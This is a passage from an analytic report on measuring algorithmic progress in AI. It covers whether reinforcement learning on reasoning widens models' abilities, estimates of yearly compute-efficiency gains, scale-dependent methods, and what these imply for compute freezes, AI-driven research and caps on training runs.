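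Work from 2026 suggests that both results are real. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems. On most maths tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the model rarely solved before this training, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024 on a programming test.

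They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies on average (2.66, compared with 3.24 for the original model), but 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model never uses a strategy, because a strategy it uses in 5 per cent of its answers would be missing from all 16 answers 44 per cent of the time.

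A higher pass@1,024 doesn't prove that a strategy is new either. If the original model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to once in 100, success is almost certain. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

Small changes in coverage are hard to interpret. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after standard training, a model gained the ability to solve 5.4 per cent of problems and lost the ability to solve 6.3 per cent. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. The initial pass@256 of 94.5 per cent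 supports them, but their opponents would also expect pass@256 to rise.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training could also build new abilities out of old ones. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to show up in pass@1,024 or for the model to learn from training on that problem directly. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the long problem 12 per cent of the time, using only steps that the original model could already do some of the time.

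For someone using the model, it also matters whether a program can check the answers. If a piece of code has automatic tests, a user of the original model can generate 256 versions and keep one that passes. Training then reduces the number of attempts needed, which is a performance gain in test-time compute. Without a check, the user cannot tell which of the 256 answers is right, and the most common answer may be wrong. Training can then make a task achievable even if the trained model produces no new solutions. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical usefulness.

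On current evidence, most of the gain in mathematics comes from making models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce. The best evidence that training also widens the range of problems a model can solve comes from tasks on which the original model rarely succeeded. These experiments used small models and mostly short training runs (200 steps in Cheng and colleagues' main comparison, against 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), so the balance could be different in the largest models.

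### Does the gain grow with model size?

Larger models seem to get more out of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters alongside their 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model had a much higher performance ceiling and passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a wider range, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at a slope that depends on the number of parameters N:

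k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

The slope increases with model size but approaches a limit, K_max. With a hypothetical N₀ of 10 billion, a model with 0.5 billion parameters would learn at 5 per cent of the maximum rate, one with 32 billion at 76 per cent and one with 72 billion at 88 per cent. In the experiments, the gains from size diminished beyond 32 billion parameters. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the largest one because it completed more training steps. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

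Results for very small models are less reliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model further trained with reinforcement learning. Only one version improved clearly across the tests, and the retest did not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15 per cent reported for another.

A steeper slope or a higher ceiling is different from a larger compute-equivalent gain. To measure how that gain changes with scale, researchers would need to take a series of models with increasing pretraining compute and test each one before and after the same kind of reasoning training. They could then work out how much more pretraining each original model would need to match its trained version. Forethought knows of no work that has measured this, but considers it likely that the gain depends strongly on scale, partly because a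 model must sometimes succeed before it can learn.

Clean comparisons are also harder to find among newer models, because their pretraining and early fine-tuning may already include reasoning. For example, Ho and Berg could not simply compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, because V3 had learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1.

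## What yearly rates of algorithmic progress combine

Forecasters often reduce algorithmic progress to one number, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. A common estimate is about 3, while in 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed about 10. In practice, these figures combine performance gains with scaling enablement, better data and some uncounted computation. Using a single rate treats all of this as a performance gain that steadily shifts the curve of performance against training compute sideways. Estimating how fast AI would improve without more compute requires separating these parts.

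### From saved compute to a yearly rate

Suppose one model reaches a certain test score with 10^24 FLOP, and two years later another reaches it with 4×10^22. The compute has fallen 25-fold in two years, or fivefold a year. In general, a saving of s over t years gives a yearly rate of

r = s^(1/t)

and a halving time of 12·ln 2/ln r months. At a rate of 3 the compute halves about every 7.6 months, and at a rate of 10 about every 3.6 months.

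Researchers estimate the rate in two main ways. One is to pick a level of performance, find successive models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and date, much as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers. Both methods require every model's training compute, performance and release date. Epoch AI points out that training compute is often unknown and that benchmarks quickly become too easy to be useful, so many of the lines are based on only a handful of models.

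A yearly rate of algorithmic progress measures whatever improvement compute does not explain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. For AI, the remainder includes gains from new architectures, optimisers and training text. It also includes gains from longer answers and tuning to popular tests, unless researchers adjust for them.

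Estimates also usually leave out the teacher model's compute when a model is distilled. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute, an apparent 33-fold gain.

### A halving every eight months

The historical baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give the total saving as 22,000-fold, which would take 9.6 years at that rate, so the total fits a decade better than the full 11 years. Over a similar period, the compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms accounted for a little under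 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute.

The estimate covers only pretraining. It is usually given as "3 times a year", but with updated data the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

The formula also assumed that all developers' methods were equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that some developers have better algorithms and data, and that these hidden differences may be linked to how much compute they use. If so, the formula would give a wrong estimate of compute's contribution, and therefore of the progress that remains after subtracting it.

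Suppose, for example, that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, better methods add 5 points a year, and typical compute grows tenfold every two years. Scores then rise by 20 points in two years, and the true rate of algorithmic progress is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2 times a year. A researcher who does not know these figures estimates the effect of compute on scores by comparing developers within a single year.

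| Developers with ten times the compute have | Apparent value of ten times the compute | Points a year left for methods | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally good methods | 10 points | 5 | 3.2 |
| better methods, worth 5 points | 15 points | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| worse methods, worth 3 points | 7 points | 6.5 | 8.5 |

The bias can therefore be in either direction. Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts the point and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He says growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. If he means the logarithmic growth rate, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.13-fold.

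### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to reduce this bias. They first had to compare models that had taken different tests, so they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(α·(P − D))

P is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

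P = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the value of compute and b is the quality of the methods and data.

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so differences between developers cannot distort the slope. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly rate is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

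The result depends heavily on k. The implied rate is 4 for the Llama 2 family, where k is 0.20, and 20 for Llama 3.1, where k is 0.12. Across the three families, the range is 1 to 50.

Ho and colleagues also tried using all the models with known compute. The rate was 2.7 when they estimated k from compute alone and about 20 when they fitted compute and release date together. Compute and methods improved over the same years, so in a fit without dates, the estimated effect of compute includes some of the progress in methods. A fit with both compute and dates has little information for separating the effects of compute and methods.

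Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated how fast the compute needed to match existing models falls. His median estimate was a factor of 16 a year, and his overall guess was 20. Epoch AI lists this figure alongside Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate of 3 and Ho's own guess from February 2026.

| Estimate | Covers | Yearly rate | Range |
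|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pretraining | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Scher | mostly pretraining | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's 2026 guess | all training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

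Ho thinks it is probably no coincidence that different approaches all allow for rapid progress. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he contributed to three of the five estimates and they all rely on published results instead of controlled experiments. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which suggests a rate of 2 to 5.

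Tuning to benchmarks does not seem to explain much of the progress. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier and could easily be due to chance.

A rate of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the basic design of language models has changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be nearly a million times more efficient. Both models are Transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences between their algorithms could account for such a large gain. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods explain much of the rest, but he is not sure that they are enough to explain all of it.

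### Catching up and moving the frontier

As the compute needed to reproduce an old result falls, smaller developers can match today's leaders sooner, but what the leaders can do next depends on improvements in the best available model.

Distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce a leading model's abilities without advancing the frontier, because even a distillation run as large as the teacher's training run would not necessarily produce a better model.

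Estimates of the compute needed to match an earlier model can also reflect differences between developers rather than progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. But the two developers had probably been using methods of different quality for some time.

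When Ho and colleagues drew lines through models of similar capability, they got rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They trust these figures less than the 6× a year from their main method. That estimate also depends on the choice of models, and rises to 9× if they use the models that get the most out of their compute instead of the most capable ones.

Their scale can also be used to separate the effect of larger training runs on frontier progress from that of better methods and data. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods and data account for about 0.30. With a k of 0.168, the remaining 0.25 would require compute to grow 4.5-fold a year, which matches the actual growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year. By this estimate, more than half of the improvement would have happened without larger training runs. But this assumes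 that better methods help equally at every level of compute, and they may have helped more because training runs were growing.

### Rebuilding the total from individual changes

Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated the gain from each major change and checked how much of the 22,000-fold total these gains could account for. They combined their scaling experiments and ablations with published results and extrapolated to their 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

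| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, with Kaplan's split between model size and data | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes to the Transformer | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88 per cent of the total gain, and both give larger gains at larger compute budgets. Shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply, so without these two the total would fall from 3,360-fold to 2.6-fold.

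If this reconstruction is right, much of the apparently steady progress came from a few old inventions becoming more valuable, rather than from new ones. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept increasing after developers adopted it, as they trained larger models.

The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and better tokenizers because the evidence for both was too uncertain. They thought better data might give a saving of up to threefold, and better tokenizers 1.7-fold. If these gains multiplied with the others, they would account for most of the gap.

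The total could be several times too high or too low, because most of it comes from extrapolating the LSTM's curve far beyond the experiments. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total at every slope the team tested.

Commentators often quote larger figures from the paper's first version. Epoch AI cites a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, and Forethought cites 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025. Neither is directly comparable with the current version's 3,360-fold gain, which is based on revised curves and a smaller compute budget. The first version's total was close to the historical estimate of 22,000-fold, so the reconstruction looked more complete than it does now.

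### How the reference algorithm changes the rate

If methods help more at larger scales, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Each model is trained with more compute than the one before, following the historical growth of 4.1-fold a year.

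The compute-equivalent gain of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM. It stays at twofold against a dense Transformer, because the team assumes that mixture-of-experts saves the same share of compute at every scale.

| Years after the first model | Training compute, relative to the first model | Gain over an LSTM, relative to the first model's | Gain over a dense Transformer |
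|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 12 | 2 |

After five years, the gain over the LSTM has grown 12-fold without any new invention, because the LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute.

The zero growth against a dense Transformer depends on the assumption about mixture-of-experts. If the saving from mixture-of-experts grew with compute as slowly as Krajewski and colleagues found, the rate would be about 9 per cent a year, still far below 63 per cent.

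Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with the LSTM shows how much worse off developers would be if they had kept the old design. A forecast of how much better next year's methods will be than this year's should be based on a reference algorithm that developers use now, because a rapid rate measured against a method from 2012 could continue for years even if current methods stopped improving.

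### If training compute stopped growing

Sanderson and colleagues divide advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, which suggests which gains would continue if training runs stopped growing. Researchers could still find compute-independent improvements such as rotary position encoding, which the team estimated saves about 1.7-fold in compute. A compute-dependent advance such as the Transformer would keep the value it had reached, but that value would stop rising.

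Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. The current version's fitted curves give a gain of about 160-fold at that budget.

Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from the LSTM. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues count would have reduced the compute needed at 10^18 FLOP by less than a factor of three. But their total leaves out better data. The 2026 experiment that tested old and new recipes on both old and new text found a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year at small, fixed budgets, which doubles efficiency about every 18 months.

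Results from larger models suggest that progress at a fixed budget could be faster. Ho and colleagues grouped models with similar training compute and found that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data are the more likely explanation, because scale-dependent methods become more valuable only when training runs grow.

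Progress measured with one training run's compute held fixed can still depend on compute used elsewhere in the field. While some developers trained models of a constant size, others could test new methods in larger runs, and larger models could write training text for smaller ones. Experiments also use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Freezing all compute would limit these other uses too, so it would probably slow progress more than past results at fixed budgets suggest.

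### Two models of a compute freeze

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of what happens when algorithms improve but compute does not. With P for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute, the usual model is

P = A·T

and the alternative, which they describe as an extreme case, is

P = min(A, T)·T

In the usual model, doubling A always doubles P. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, developers have methods that need more compute than they can supply. The table shows the difference in arbitrary units.

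| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability, usual model | Capability, alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the alternative model, capability never rises above 10,000 while compute stays at 100. Once compute increases tenfold, the better algorithms become useful and capability rises a hundredfold.

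Past data could make the alternative model look like the usual one. Suppose A was always larger than T. A researcher who estimated the quality of algorithms by dividing capability by compute would get T²/T, which is T. If compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms would also appear to improve fourfold a year, even if nobody had found a new one. This apparent progress would end when compute stopped growing.

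Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the usual model comes mainly from very small models and single-layer LSTMs, so Cunningham and colleagues overstate it when they call it conclusive. The truth probably lies between the two models, since some known improvements, such as better data filtering, help at small scales and may help less at large ones.

### Did growing compute steer the research?

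The same appendix offers another explanation for why so many important methods work best at large scale. Researchers knew that compute was growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that would use it well. If compute had been scarce, they would have gained little from such methods and could not have tested them. They might have put the same effort into improving small training runs, as many university laboratories do today.

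If so, progress after a freeze could be faster than past progress at fixed compute suggests, because researchers would change what they looked for. There is some evidence that concentrated effort on small models produces gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But a target from 2019 mostly measures the resources needed to catch up with older models, and training time also falls when programs use chips more fully.

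It is less clear whether AI systems could do this research themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

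### AI-driven research

Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors faster and faster without needing more compute. A higher yearly rate of algorithmic progress makes this look more likely, because it means that a given amount of research has produced more progress, so AI systems doing the research might produce more too.

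Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. One point on the index is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. With g_A for the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_R for that of research effort and u for the increase in research effort from each extra point, their condition for progress to keep accelerating is roughly

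(g_A/g_R) · u · 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so g_A/g_R is 1 and u must exceed about 15 per cent. They estimate that u has recently been about 9 per cent, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and they think those reports are probably exaggerated.

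Other published rates give a different answer. The table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress and keeps their other assumptions.

| Algorithmic efficiency rises each year by a factor of | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.57 | 37% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |

The estimated 9 per cent would be enough at Ho's rate of 10, but far too little at the 1.57 measured with small, fixed budgets. Researchers therefore cannot settle the question with this calculation until they know how much of the yearly rate would remain if compute stopped growing. After studying the evidence on scale, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he does not rule it out.

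Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods could make an explosion either less or more likely. The argument that they make it less likely is that past progress at constant compute was slower than forecasters thought, so future progress at constant compute should be slower too.

There may be more algorithmic progress to come than the past suggests, because each increase in compute may make a new set of methods worth using. Nobody knows how many such methods there are at budgets that developers have not yet reached. If compute stopped growing at 10^32 FLOP per run instead of 10^27, researchers might find many improvements that do not work at all today. Larger experiments could also make good methods easier to recognise, because a bigger gain over a well-tuned older method is easier to detect.

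This second argument makes the outcome more uncertain, but gives little reason to expect any particular number of new methods. It also applies mainly to a freeze that comes after a large increase in compute. For a freeze at today's budgets, the record of slower progress is more relevant.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. It also calls for restrictions on research into algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would match a run of 2.4×10^26 FLOP using the original methods. If the compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year instead, it would match a run of only about 10^25 FLOP.

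Forethought concludes that if most progress depends on scale, a cap would hold back capabilities for longer than such proposals assume, and there would be less need to ban or monitor research. The strength of this conclusion depends on how researchers respond. A lasting cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work well with less compute than the cap allows. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could continue this way under a freeze. Developers could also distil models trained before the cap took effect, or use more compute when running a model, unless the rules covered this too.

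*AI 2040* proposes the opposite policy, which would slow algorithmic progress while letting the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought thinks algorithmic progress would be hard to slow under these conditions, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might need 100 times less compute than an LSTM, so researchers with enough compute would be unlikely to overlook it for long.
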